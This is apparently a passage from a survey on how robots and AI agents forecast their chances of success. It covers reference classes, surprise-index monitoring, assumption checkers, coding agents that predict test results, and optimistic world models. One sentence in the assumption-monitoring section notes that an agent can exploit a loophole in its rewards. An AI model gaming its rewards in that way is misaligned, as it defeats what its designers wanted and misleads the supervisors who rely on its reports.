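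One reply is to use a more general class. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Brown, Lux and Cowan recommend comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Kahneman and Tversky suggest forecasting a different quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be comparable, because both reflect how realistic the planners were. Similarly, a robot with no record in the new town can use its record of first trips in other new towns, if it has one, along with its forecasts for them. If it simulated an 80% chance of success each time and succeeded on half of those trips, it should discount its next simulated 80% by the same amount.

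Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that an organisation has never tried before, because planners are most optimistic about those. Critics such as Love and colleagues reply that a record can measure familiar risks but can't show the probability of something that has never happened. Both can be right. A record of first attempts shows how often unforeseen problems have occurred, which is better than assuming there will be none, but it doesn't show the risk of problems worse than any in the record.

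### When the agent changes

A student's habits may last for years, but developers can retrain an AI agent overnight, which makes its old record out of date. In Hathidara's results, the ALFWorld agent's average confidence fell from 71% to 54% after 28 rounds of training on the Brier reward and the first bonus, to 29% after 60 rounds and to about 15% at the end. Its success rate on test tasks was almost the same before and after training, so a correction curve fitted at the start would have made its final confidence reports far too low. In TextWorld, the success rate rose from 15% to 26%, so the untrained agent's record would have underestimated the trained agent's chances.

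Updating a model can even reverse what a signal means. Before training, Hathidara could predict success fairly well from *token entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Low entropy, meaning that the model strongly favoured particular words, was associated with success, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81 in the three environments. After training on recorded attempts, the AUROC was 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop. Low entropy had become a mild sign of failure in those two environments, so a supervisor who still took it as a sign of success would have tended to trust the wrong attempts.

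People can also change how they forecast, sometimes because their forecasts will be corrected. Cantarelli and colleagues cite warnings that sponsors who expect an uplift may submit lower estimates. An uplift calculated from older, more honest estimates would then be too small.

The usual reply is to collect a new record. British officials did this in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, sixteen years after the original guidance. A software agent can often repeat a set of test tasks within hours of an update, and 100 attempts will estimate its success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Real deliveries are slower and more expensive to repeat. Until there are enough new trips, the dispatcher can use earlier updates as a reference class. If the success rate fell by as much as five points after some past updates and rose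 by as much as ten after others, the forecast after the next update should allow for a similar range.

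## The view that a forecast must be checked while the task is under way

A forecast can also go out of date because the surroundings change, sometimes after the agent has set off. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a rescue team that sends robots to carry supplies through a disaster area. Falling debris can block a route that was clear when a robot made its forecast, and the team will keep relying on that forecast unless something prompts the robot to revise it.

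The robot could simulate the rest of the task again at every step, but that may take too much computing power, and most of the simulations would be wasted because nothing had changed. Besides the final result, its earlier simulated runs predict where it will be after ten seconds and what its sensors will detect there. Comparing these intermediate predictions with what it observes takes less computing power, and the robot can do it long before the outcome of the delivery is known.

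### Measuring surprise

Conlon and colleagues make this comparison with the *surprise index*, which Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, trace to a 1976 paper by Habbema on diagnosing diseases. The index is the total probability, under the agent's model, of all events less likely than the one observed:

SI(e) = sum of P(x) over all events x with P(x) < P(e)

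A low value means a surprising observation. Suppose a robot's model gives these probabilities for the number of craters in view at the next step:

| Craters in view | Probability | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 |

If the robot sees two craters, the less likely events are three and four craters, so the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, three craters would raise an alarm but two would not.

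The index resembles the p-value used in hypothesis tests, except that a p-value also counts the observed event and any that are equally likely. The difference matters when there are only a few possible events. Even if the model in the table is correct, the robot will see three or four craters 10% of the time, so a threshold of 0.05 produces twice as many false alarms as one might expect. A fair die is a more extreme case, because no face is less likely than any other and every roll therefore has an index of 0. Using the p-value instead would fix both problems.

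For measurements that follow a bell curve, such as a position, exact ties have no effect. Ratheesh and colleagues note that under a correct model the index is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. Over 20 independent checks at that threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### From a surprise to a new forecast

Conlon and colleagues' algorithm, *event-triggered generalized outcome assessment*, starts with a world model, the task, an outcome threshold for each result that matters, and a surprise threshold for each measurement the robot will monitor. The robot simulates the task from its starting state and stores the predicted distribution of each measurement at each time step. It uses the same simulations to compute its confidence, with the score for ranked outcomes described earlier, and reports that confidence to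 the operator.

During the task, the robot repeats a loop (line 6). It observes its state (line 7), looks up its prediction for that moment (line 8), computes the surprise index for each measurement and keeps the lowest (line 9), and compares that value with the threshold (line 10). If the value is at or below the threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state (line 11), replaces the stored predictions (line 12), and computes and reports a new confidence (lines 13 and 14). Otherwise it carries on (lines 15 and 16).

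Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three sites on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements erratic. The robot had learned to drive on an empty map and could not steer around obstacles, so it could usefully decide only which site to head for. One version chose a site at random, and a second chose the site with the highest confidence at the start. A third began the same way as the second but reassessed whenever the index for the craters or dust zones in view fell below 0.05, and could then switch sites. Each version attempted 100 deliveries on a fixed map and 100 on a map whose obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

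On the fixed map, both versions that assessed their chances delivered more often than the random one, and reassessing did not improve the results further. When the obstacles moved, the version that reassessed did significantly better than the other two.

In the second experiment, the robot always headed for the same site. In 100 runs, the map started empty, gained obstacles at step 10 and lost them at step 30. In another 100, the map started with obstacles, lost them and then gained new ones. The robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished, so the method can detect when the robot's chances improve as well as when they worsen.

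The robot's model was a copy of the simulator, with the same rules of movement, so it could be wrong only about where the obstacles were. The robot's sensor corrected the map for everything within ten squares. The experiments therefore show that reassessment works when an agent can see what has changed and already knows how the change will affect its task. They don't show that the new forecasts were calibrated, because Conlon and colleagues compared confidence with the difficulty of the task, not with the share of deliveries that succeeded.

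### A trial on a real robot

In their 2024 study, Conlon and colleagues tried the method on a Clearpath Jackal, a small ground robot. It drove about four metres along a fixed path in a laboratory, and once a second it compared its position with predictions from ten simulated drives. Sandbags lay on the path in the first two conditions, but the model included them only in the first. In the third, someone put a cardboard box in the robot's way after it had set off. Across 20 drives in each condition, the index averaged 0.91, 0.60 and 0.26 respectively. The corresponding averages in simulation were 0.88, 0.16 and 0.08.

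The index clearly separated the three conditions, but 0.91 is too high for an accurate model. By Ratheesh and colleagues' reasoning, the index for a single measurement should average 0.5, and the robot used the lowest of three, which should average even less. An average of 0.91 suggests that the model predicted far more scatter than there was. In related simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread of one metre so that the model could not predict a single exact position. With that setting, a robot must be almost two metres from its predicted position before the index falls below 0.05, which is a long way in a test area of four metres by ten.

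Those simulations also compared alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which kept the forecasts more up to date but took more time. Checking the index took 0.003 seconds and reassessing took 46 seconds, on a task where the robot was supposed to drive for at most 60 seconds. The researchers suggest that a Mars rover might justify a more sensitive setting than a food delivery robot, which must avoid needless delays. They measured accuracy against a robot that reassessed at every step using the same model, so the results show how current the forecasts were, not how often they came true.

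Finally, Conlon acted as supervisor in ten demonstrations. Each time, a box blocked the robot's path and the robot stopped. It fell behind its predicted positions, which set off the alarm, and it simulated the drive again with the box added to its model. It then reported "very bad confidence", so Conlon steered it around the box and handed back control. After another assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and drove to the goal. The demonstrations show that the parts work together on a real machine, but not that the reports help ordinary operators, since Conlon knew the system and what was about to happen. The researchers say they have yet to test this with human participants.

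### Monitoring what the designers assumed

An agent can monitor whether its designers' assumptions hold, instead of waiting for a prediction to fail. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) built a simulated robot that uses an overhead camera to find its way to a charger. Its software relies on several assumptions, including that the camera image is clear, obstacles don't move and the wheels drive straight. For nearly every assumption, the researchers wrote a *checker*, a small program that tests at each moment whether the assumption holds.

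To make a forecast, the robot estimates how long the trip will take if every assumption holds. It then finds the 15 moments from past trips when the checkers' results were most like the current ones, and looks up how much longer than estimated those trips took. Suppose the estimate is 100 seconds and the limit is 300. If 12 of the 15 trips took less than three times their estimates, and all 15 count equally, the forecast is 0.8. In effect, at every moment the robot chooses a new reference class of trips that were going wrong in the same way.

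Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, with various faults in the camera and wheels. Trips with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers used the records from two mazes to forecast success in the other two. Forecasts based on the checkers distinguished successful trips from failed ones fairly well from early in the trip. Forecasts based only on the robot's speed and the distance covered were worse at first but became good later, and combining the two did best overall. These results don't show whether the forecasts were calibrated.

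The self-assessment required over 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the robot's behaviour. But once the robot had completed a tenth of the trip, smaller sets of checkers did about as well as the full set, so designers may be able to leave many of them out.

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) introduced sudden changes partway through a task. When the camera image became noisy after 60 seconds, the forecast based on checkers dropped at once, while the one based on progress adjusted slowly. In another run, damage to a wheel made the robot drive in circles. The checkers detected the fault, but the robot kept predicting success for some time because the damage was at least twice as severe as any in its records.

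The researchers also tested a real robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table. For the first minute, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect this did not work properly, so the forecast based on checkers stayed high. The forecast based on progress fell within 30 to 40 seconds, because it did not depend on identifying why the arm was making no progress.

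Israelsen and colleagues raise the more general difficulty that a sophisticated agent depends on more assumptions than its designers can realistically list and check. Even if it violates no assumption, an agent can fail to do what its designers wanted by exploiting a loophole in its rewards.

### Coding agents that forecast each step

Coding agents can readily check their predictions, because a program can often read the result of a command as soon as it has run. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained software-repair language models to predict these results. Before each command, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and forecasts whether the test it is about to run will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also decides whether to trust the forecast or abstain, which means running the command without committing to the forecast.

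The agent first learned from recorded repairs labelled with the real results, and then from its own attempts. A trusted forecast earned a reward α if it was right and a penalty γ if it was wrong, while abstaining cost a fixed amount κ. If the forecast has a chance p of being right, trusting it earns on average

pα − (1 − p)γ

With α = 1 and γ = 3, for example, this is positive only if p is above 0.75. Abstaining also carries a penalty, κ, which slightly lowers the threshold for trusting a forecast. If κ is 0.2, the agent should trust any forecast with more than a 70% chance of being right. A separate part of the training raised the probability that the agent gave to the result that occurred.

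During training on its own attempts, the largest model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. That rise is harder to interpret than the effect on the agent's work, because its significance depends on how often the tests pass. The agent solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, compared with 51.0% for an agent with matching training but no forecasts. An agent that learned to forecast but received no step-by-step rewards for its decisions solved 54.2%, so about half of the gain came with the forecasts and the rest with those rewards.

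The trained agent can also use its forecasts to choose actions. When it abstains or predicts failure, it drafts three alternatives and runs the command with the best forecast. This raised a medium-sized model's success rate from 46.2% to 48.6%. The largest model gained only 0.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in its score. The best of four forecasts also tends to be too optimistic, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

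Ge and colleagues' agent predicts whether individual steps will pass or fail, but it doesn't give a supervisor the probability that the whole repair will succeed. It could correctly predict the result of every test it runs and still submit a bad repair, because hidden tests that it never runs determine whether the repair succeeds. By contrast, Conlon and colleagues' robot revises its forecast for the whole task when a prediction fails.

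### Surprise and danger

An observation can be very surprising without affecting the agent's chances. If the delivery truck passes an unexpected street market two blocks from its route, the surprise index may drop to zero even though the danger hasn't changed. This does little harm, since a new simulation will give about the same forecast and the truck loses only the time needed to run it. Designers can avoid many of these false alarms by monitoring only measurements that are relevant to success, as Conlon and colleagues did with craters and dust.

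A more serious problem arises when bad news is not surprising. Suppose the truck's model is correct and gives the gang a 50% chance of going north, a 30% chance of heading for the truck's route and a 20% chance of going south. The truck succeeds 20% of the time if the gang heads for its route and 90% of the time otherwise, so its forecast at the start is 0.69. If the gang then heads for the route, the surprise index is 0.20, well above the threshold, so the truck keeps reporting 0.69 when its real chance is 0.2. The forecast is out of date even though the model is correct. If the truck had stored enough simulated runs, it could correct the forecast with little computation by counting successes only among the runs in which the gang made the same move.

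A faulty model can also go unnoticed because it predicts too much variation. Ratheesh and colleagues simulated a spacecraft whose sensor was either more or less noisy than its model assumed. When the actual noise variance was 1.5 or 2 times the assumed value, the index went to zero. When it was half or three quarters of the assumed value, the index quickly rose to 1, so an alarm that responds only to low values would not have sounded. A robot that overestimates noise in this way might be too pessimistic about its chances and receive no prompt to revise its estimate. Designers can catch this error by checking whether the index is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many observations, since values that cluster near 1 also indicate a bad model.

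Ratheesh and colleagues computed the index for all measurements so far as a group, which can reveal errors that are too small to notice one at a time. If 20 independent measurements are each 1.5 standard deviations from their predicted values, each has an index of 0.13, which would not trigger an alarm, but the index for all 20 together is about 0.001. This method requires more computation, which grows with the number of measurements and may become impractical on long tasks.

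No such check can detect an error that has not yet affected anything the agent observes. The truck's predictions may be right at every junction until it reaches the ambush at the bridge. An agent can get some warning by checking whether it has been anywhere similar before. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that compares camera images with places it already knows and asks a person about its competence when nothing is similar enough. In tests on recordings from an office building, the robot learned that it could find people in corridors but not in laboratory rooms, where furniture hid them. This method would help the truck if the bridge looked unfamiliar, but it would not reveal an ambush on a familiar street.

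Even when a warning prompts a new forecast, that forecast may repeat the old mistake. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that their index shows when a robot's competence may have changed but not how, and that the new simulation is useful only if the robot has detected the obstacle and understood it. A concrete block and a cardboard box may be the same size, but one is easier for the robot to drive over.

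Suppose a truck has 100 seconds for a route that takes 60 at full speed, but mud that it can't detect halves its speed, so it will need 120. After 30 seconds it has covered only a quarter of the route, so it raises an alarm and simulates the remaining three quarters at full speed. It predicts that the whole trip will take 75 seconds. After 60 seconds it has covered half the route, and its new forecast is 90. However often it reassesses, the truck will keep predicting an on-time arrival until 80 seconds have passed. If it had used the first 30 seconds to correct its estimate of its own speed, it would have predicted 120 seconds at that point. A truck that can't tell what is wrong could instead look up how past trips with similar alarms ended, as Gautam and colleagues' robot does, provided that its records include faults as severe as this one.

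## Whether predictive models foresee failure

The four views differ most directly on the model that makes the forecast. An agent can judge its chances from simulated runs only if those runs fail where real ones would. Acharya and colleagues found that a learned model's runs met this condition fairly well for a pole on a cart and an arm pushing a ball. Robots that handle everyday objects need much larger models, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether those models predict failure.

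### How small errors add up

Suppose the delivery truck must get through 50 steps, any failed step ends the trip, and each step succeeds 97% of the time. The truck's chance of arriving is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. A model that gives each step a 99% chance of success predicts 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The model is off by 39 percentage points for the whole trip but by only two for each step, and an engineer who checked it one step at a time would need about 300 recorded steps to be fairly sure that the error was real.

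Errors also compound when a model is too pessimistic. If it estimates a 0.97 chance of success at each step when the true chance is 0.99, it predicts 0.22 for a trip that succeeds 61% of the time. The forecast is this far off because the errors all lean the same way. If the true chance were 0.97 throughout and the model estimated 0.98 at half of the steps and 0.96 at the other half, the errors would cancel and the forecast would still be 0.22.

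A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how large the total error can get. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh in 2002. In words, the error in a predicted return is at most the average error of the single-step predictions, multiplied by the effective number of steps and by the largest possible return. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

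|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ V_max / (1 − γ) × E[ ‖P̂(· | s, a) − P(· | s, a)‖₁ ]

J(π) is the policy's true average return and Ĵ(π) is the model's prediction of it. P and P̂ are the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between them over all possible next states. V_max is the largest possible return. The discount factor γ sets the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ is 0.98. E is an average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real world.

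The truck shows where the lemma comes from. The error that step t adds to the forecast is the real chance of reaching that step, times the model's error there, times the model's predicted chance of finishing afterwards:

0.97^(t−1) × 0.02 × 0.99^(50−t)

The sum of this over all 50 steps is exactly the gap of 0.39. Replacing the last factor with 1, its maximum, gives an upper limit of 0.52. The general formula gives a limit twice as large, because it includes both the probability the model wrongly adds to one result and the probability it wrongly takes from another.

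Jiang describes the error as growing linearly with the number of steps, while the survey describes it as growing with the square. Both are right, because the error also depends on V_max, the highest total reward the agent can earn. V_max stays at 1 if only the task's success counts, which gives linear growth, but it grows with the length of the run if the agent earns a reward at every step, which gives the square. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the classic limit with one that grows more slowly than the model's error.

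Engineers usually can't measure the average error in the lemma, because they test a model on recorded data and the policy may reach situations that aren't in the data. Jiang explains that the measured error still limits the average if the data cover the policy. For example, if no situation is more than ten times as common under the policy as in the recordings, the policy's average error is at most ten times the measured error. If a truck crosses a bridge that is missing from the recordings, the measured error doesn't limit the average.

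Neural networks often do worse than the lemma seems to allow, and Jiang suggests that the single-step error is the cause. The lemma assumes that the model's probabilities for the next state are nearly right. Most deep-learning models instead predict one next state, and engineers train them to keep it close to the real one. That is enough when similar states have similar prospects, as in many steering problems. But a predicted image of a gripper holding a drawer handle may look almost the same as the real one, in which the gripper closed two millimetres short and can't open the drawer.

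Training can also make a model too pessimistic. In one of Jiang's counterexamples, retold here with the truck, the gang goes left or right at random, and a truck that sees which way it went and takes the other road always succeeds. Some developers train models only to predict the rewards that followed recorded sequences of actions. If the recorded truck turned at random, the correct model has an average squared error of 1/2. A false model, in which either road works half the time whatever the truck sees, has an error of 1/4. Training would therefore favour the false model, which predicts a 0.5 chance of success for a policy that always succeeds.

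### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a model describes 99 roads correctly but shows the hundredth, which is closed, as a shortcut. A truck that drove at random would rarely try that road, so the model would look accurate when tested on the truck's trips. But a planner that searches for the highest predicted return will choose the false shortcut every time. If the model had instead shown an open road as closed, the planner would have avoided it. The planner therefore favours options that the model overrates, which is another form of the optimizer's curse.

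Planning many steps ahead gives the planner more chances to find such a mistake. With five possible moves at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences, and just one that passes through a favourable error can mislead the planner. The best-looking sequence may also be unlike anything in the recordings, where the simulation lemma's guarantee is weakest.

An agent that keeps learning will correct its overly optimistic predictions first. For example, a truck that expects a closed road to be open will drive there, record that it is closed, and plan around it from then on. An overly pessimistic prediction can last much longer. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose model gives a good action no chance of a good result, so the agent may never try the action and discover the mistake.

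### Calibrating each step

Malik and colleagues correct the model's probabilities before the planner uses them. The agent sets aside some of its recorded steps and trains the model on the rest. For each step it set aside, it finds where the real next state fell in the predicted distribution. If only 75% of results fall below the model's 90th percentile, a correction curve relabels that point as the 75th percentile. The agent then plans with the corrected model, collects new data and repeats the process.

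The researchers tried this on a program that orders perishable goods, using sales records for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Correcting the model reduced the total of spoiled and missing units from 20,506 to 16,793. The uncorrected program had ordered too little. With the correction, it ordered more, so spoilage rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of units shipped while shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8%. On a simulated running robot, the corrected model needed about half as much data as the previous best method. These results show that the correction improved decisions, but not whether the predicted returns came true.

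Malik and colleagues also prove that a model with calibrated steps gives the right value for a policy. That value is an average over the states the policy visits in the long run, and the model must be calibrated on those states. The proof doesn't cover a forecast for one trip from one starting point. Suppose that steps succeed 99% of the time in the north of town and 95% of the time in the south, and the recordings contain equal numbers of both. A model that predicts 0.97 everywhere is calibrated for single steps. It gives any 50-step trip a 0.22 chance of success, but the true chance is 0.61 in the north and 0.08 in the south.

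Malik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which agent B in the first section also had. A model calibrated on past steps can also become miscalibrated as soon as the planner changes the policy, which is one reason to keep collecting new data.

The method corrects each measured quantity separately, which is practical for a robot with a few joints. But many of the newest robot models predict images, and a small colour image contains over 200,000 numbers that depend on one another.

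### Models that predict success too often

These models take a camera image and a series of robot arm movements and generate a video of what should follow. A person or another AI model then judges whether the video shows success. Developers train the video models mostly on recordings of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn that a gripper near a cup leads to a lifted cup, no matter what the gripper does.

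In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to predict success for failing actions *optimism bias*. They altered successful movements in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go early or tilting the wrist. They then scored how often each of 12 model configurations predicted the expected failure. Scores ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and nine of the 12 were below 50%.

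Extra training on mostly successful recordings seemed to make the problem worse. After this training, a small version of the DreamDojo model completed 92% of tasks under normal actions, up from 14%, but its score for preserving failure fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A larger version improved from 18% to 92% under normal actions, while its score for preserving failure stayed at 12.8%.

The size of the bias is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered movements would fail and did not carry them out. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, and only 484 of 1,680 altered attempts failed. Even at the strongest setting, only 47% failed. The two groups used different robots and tasks, so the failure rate may not apply to MiraBench, but some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic could have been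 right. A model that can rarely produce a successful-looking video will tend to look good at predicting failure, which may explain part of the small DreamDojo's fall. It can't be the whole explanation, because the larger version also completed few normal tasks before the extra training and still scored badly on failures.

### Training on verified failures

Xu and colleagues first examined existing models, including Cosmos Policy, which chooses a robot's actions, predicts the images that will follow and gives the result a value between 0 and 1. On four suites of simulated tasks from LIBERO, its values barely separated failing from succeeding actions, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.52. They also tested a version made for a two-armed robot by freezing the recorded movements, reversing them or opening both grippers. The reported changes in predicted value were all smaller than 0.01.

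Their remedy, *CureWM*, starts from a successful demonstration. It keeps the movements unchanged up to a certain moment, such as the grasp, then alters the rest by several different amounts. The simulator or the real robot carries out each altered version, so the label records what actually happened. The model then trains on these failures and the versions that still succeeded, along with its original data, without any change to its design or training objective.

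For LIBERO, Xu and colleagues added 242 verified failures and 580 successes to the training data, all from the Goal suite. They compared the resulting model with one that was trained for the same extra amount on the original data alone. The table gives the comparison model's figure first, then the new model's. A value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

| Task suite | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | AUROC |
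|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80%, then 30% | 31%, then 38% | 0.495, then 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64%, then 48% | 36%, then 35% | 0.522, then 0.629 |
| Object | 54%, then 37% | 57%, then 59% | 0.466, then 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5%, then 2.5% | 99%, then 99% | 0.483, then 0.493 |

The Goal figures come from 484 failures and 1,196 successes that the researchers kept out of the added training data. The four CureWM models they trained predicted success for 30% to 43% of the failures, and the main model, shown in the table, did best. Discrimination between failures and successes improved clearly, though false alarms on Goal also rose. Most of the gain came from the weak grip, early release and wrist tilt alterations, but false alarms for wrist tilt rose from 35% to 68%.

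On LIBERO-10, the model predicted failure for 99% of successes, so its low optimism (it predicted success for just 2.5% of failures) doesn't show that it could foresee failure. It may have predicted failure so often because it learned discounted values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain success 100 steps away has a value of only 0.37, which is below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would not have helped the model tell successes from failures, because its AUROC was only 0.49, about chance.

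Another experiment shows how training can create the same illusion. The researchers labelled all the altered attempts as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model predicted success for only 10% of its training failures, compared with 17% for the correctly trained model. But it had mostly learned to give low values, even to successful actions, for which its average value had dropped to 0.15.

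### Why one action per situation is not enough

It may seem that a model could learn about failure from any recording of a failed attempt. Xu and colleagues prove that it need not. Suppose that in every recorded situation x the robot took a single action, given by its policy π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) that uses both the situation and the action. There is another predictor that ignores the action:

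h(x) = f(x, π(x))

On every recorded example, a equals π(x), so the two predictors make the same predictions and have the same training error. If the truck always turned left at the bridge and was always caught, the recordings fit "left turns at the bridge fail" and "the bridge is dangerous" equally well. Only the first explanation allows that a right turn might succeed.

Recording two actions with different results from the same situation distinguishes predictors that use the action from those that ignore it. A predictor that ignores the action must give both actions the same probability of success, and the best choice is 0.5. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its total loss is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for each pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero.

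To test this in practice, the researchers trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 new failures by the robot's own policy. They matched the number of failures per task, the successful examples and the length of training. On the 484 test failures, the first model predicted success 47% of the time and the second 67%. On average, the first model assigned successful actions a value 0.124 higher than failing ones, while the second assigned them a value only 0.014 higher.

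The experiment is consistent with the proof, but does not show that the shared beginnings of the attempts caused the difference, because the test failures were also altered demonstrations and the first model had trained on failures more like them. The proof also shows only that a model can ignore actions and still fit its data. It may not do so in practice, because a policy that acts partly at random sometimes tries different actions in similar situations, and a network can apply what it learned in one situation to another.

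CureWM also worked on a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down. Xu and colleagues tested whether the predicted final image was closer to a recording of the real success or of the real failure. A model with extra training only on successes predicted an image closer to the success in 27 of 30 failing attempts, compared with 10 for CureWM models. The test requires recordings of both results, so a robot could not use it to forecast the outcome of a new attempt. Training on the cup task did not reliably help with picking up a cube.

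Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. On LIBERO, the robot completed about 97% of its tasks with either model. In simulated kitchen tasks, Xu and colleagues let the robot choose among several actions by their predicted values, and found no statistically reliable benefit. One version trained on failed grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before training. The same network also chooses the robot's actions, so training on failed movements may have led it to copy some of them.

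### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Developers often want to use a world model to find the best of several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats agreement between predicted and real policy outcomes as the central measure of such a model, and researchers commonly report this agreement as a correlation. But the correlation can be perfect even when the predicted success rates are far from the real ones. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1 and the average error is 30 points. A developer could still use these predictions to pick the best policy, but someone deciding whether to rely on the first policy would expect it to succeed three times as often as it does.

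Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of success rates directly in *DreamTrue*. They trained their video model partly on altered movements whose real results nobody had recorded. A second model, which had learned from human labels to spot visible faults such as an object rising after a missed grasp, scored the generated videos. Training the video model this way reduced the share of videos with implausible contact between robot and object from 48% to 6%.

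DreamTrue and an older model, Ctrl-World, then generated videos from the recorded movements of 240 attempts by four policies at three two-armed tasks in a simulator. People judged the videos without knowing which model had made them. DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, and Ctrl-World's by 12.9. DreamTrue showed success in 12 of the 144 attempts that had failed, and Ctrl-World in 26.

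Having the recorded movements makes this easier than forecasting in advance. A policy that sees its grasp fail may try again, so its movements can reveal what happened. In *ViTacWorld*, Huang, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which the policy reacted to images and touch signals that the model generated. They compared three versions of a policy on four tasks, including plugging in a charger and peeling a cucumber. Each version made 50 real attempts at each task, and each real attempt was matched with one simulated attempt from the same starting position.

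| World model | Correlation with actual success rates | Average size of error | Average error, with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue, from Li and colleagues | 0.96 | 7.1 points | 0.4 too high |
| Ctrl-World, from Li and colleagues | 0.86 | 12.9 points | 5.4 too high |
| ViTacWorld, from Huang and colleagues | 0.86 | 12.3 points | 9.0 too low |

Ctrl-World and ViTacWorld have the same correlation, and their errors are nearly the same size on average, but one overestimated success and the other underestimated it. ViTacWorld had trained on a policy's real attempts, including failed ones, which may partly explain the difference. It ranked the three versions correctly on every task, but its largest error was 26 points, and Huang and colleagues recommend using it only to compare versions.

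*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) gives another example of good ranking with biased forecasts. Both models it compares tended to make tasks easier than they really were, even though further training had improved one model's ranking of the policies.

The direction of the error can depend on how good the policy is. Suppose a model shows 10% of failures as successes and 10% of successes as failures. It will predict 18% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time and 82% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. It ranks the two correctly but overestimates the weak policy and underestimates the strong one. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that a model it used for comparison underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. The policies' success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, which makes them easier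 to rank.

Correlations also depend heavily on which policies researchers compare. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.986 for Ctrl-World and 0.978 for its own model, BWM, across five versions of one policy that differ in ability. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) reports 0.173 and 0.039 for the same two models. It compares three versions of that policy and two other policies, and averages the correlations from 20 separate tasks. The best of its seven models reached 0.597. Random variation can't explain such low figures, because repeating the attempts in the original simulator gave 0.942.

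Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the effect. A robot that relied on these models would overestimate its chances in the scene where the policy does worse, underestimate them in the scene where it does better, or both.

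Even a high correlation is weak evidence when there are few policies. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculates that, with a correlation of 0.971 across four policies, a developer who picks the policy the model rates highest could still get a success rate on a task about 30 percentage points below that of the best policy.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would check forecasts that an agent made before acting. Researchers would choose the policies and starting positions in advance, including some positions where a small change would make the policy fail, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They would run each policy many times in the world model from each position and record the share of successes as the forecast. The robot would then make repeated real attempts from the same positions, which would also show how accurate any forecast could be.

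The test should also include plans that a planner chose using the same model, because planners tend to choose plans whose chances the model overestimates. Testing only separately trained policies would miss these errors. The researchers should also make a simple forecast from each policy's past success rate on the task, which they could compare with the model's forecast on average error, Brier score and AUROC within each task. Detecting an average bias of five percentage points would take about 400 real attempts, because the standard error of a success rate near one half is 2.5 points with that many attempts.

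The results would bear on all four views. If the model's forecasts were more accurate than the past success rate and unbiased even for plans the planner chose, agents could rely on their own simulations. If the forecasts were accurate for other policies but too high for the planner's choices, the agent would need to correct for how it chose the plan. If the past success rate were more accurate, the details in the simulation would add more error than information. If forecasts made at the start were poor but new ones made halfway through were good, checks during the task would be worthwhile.

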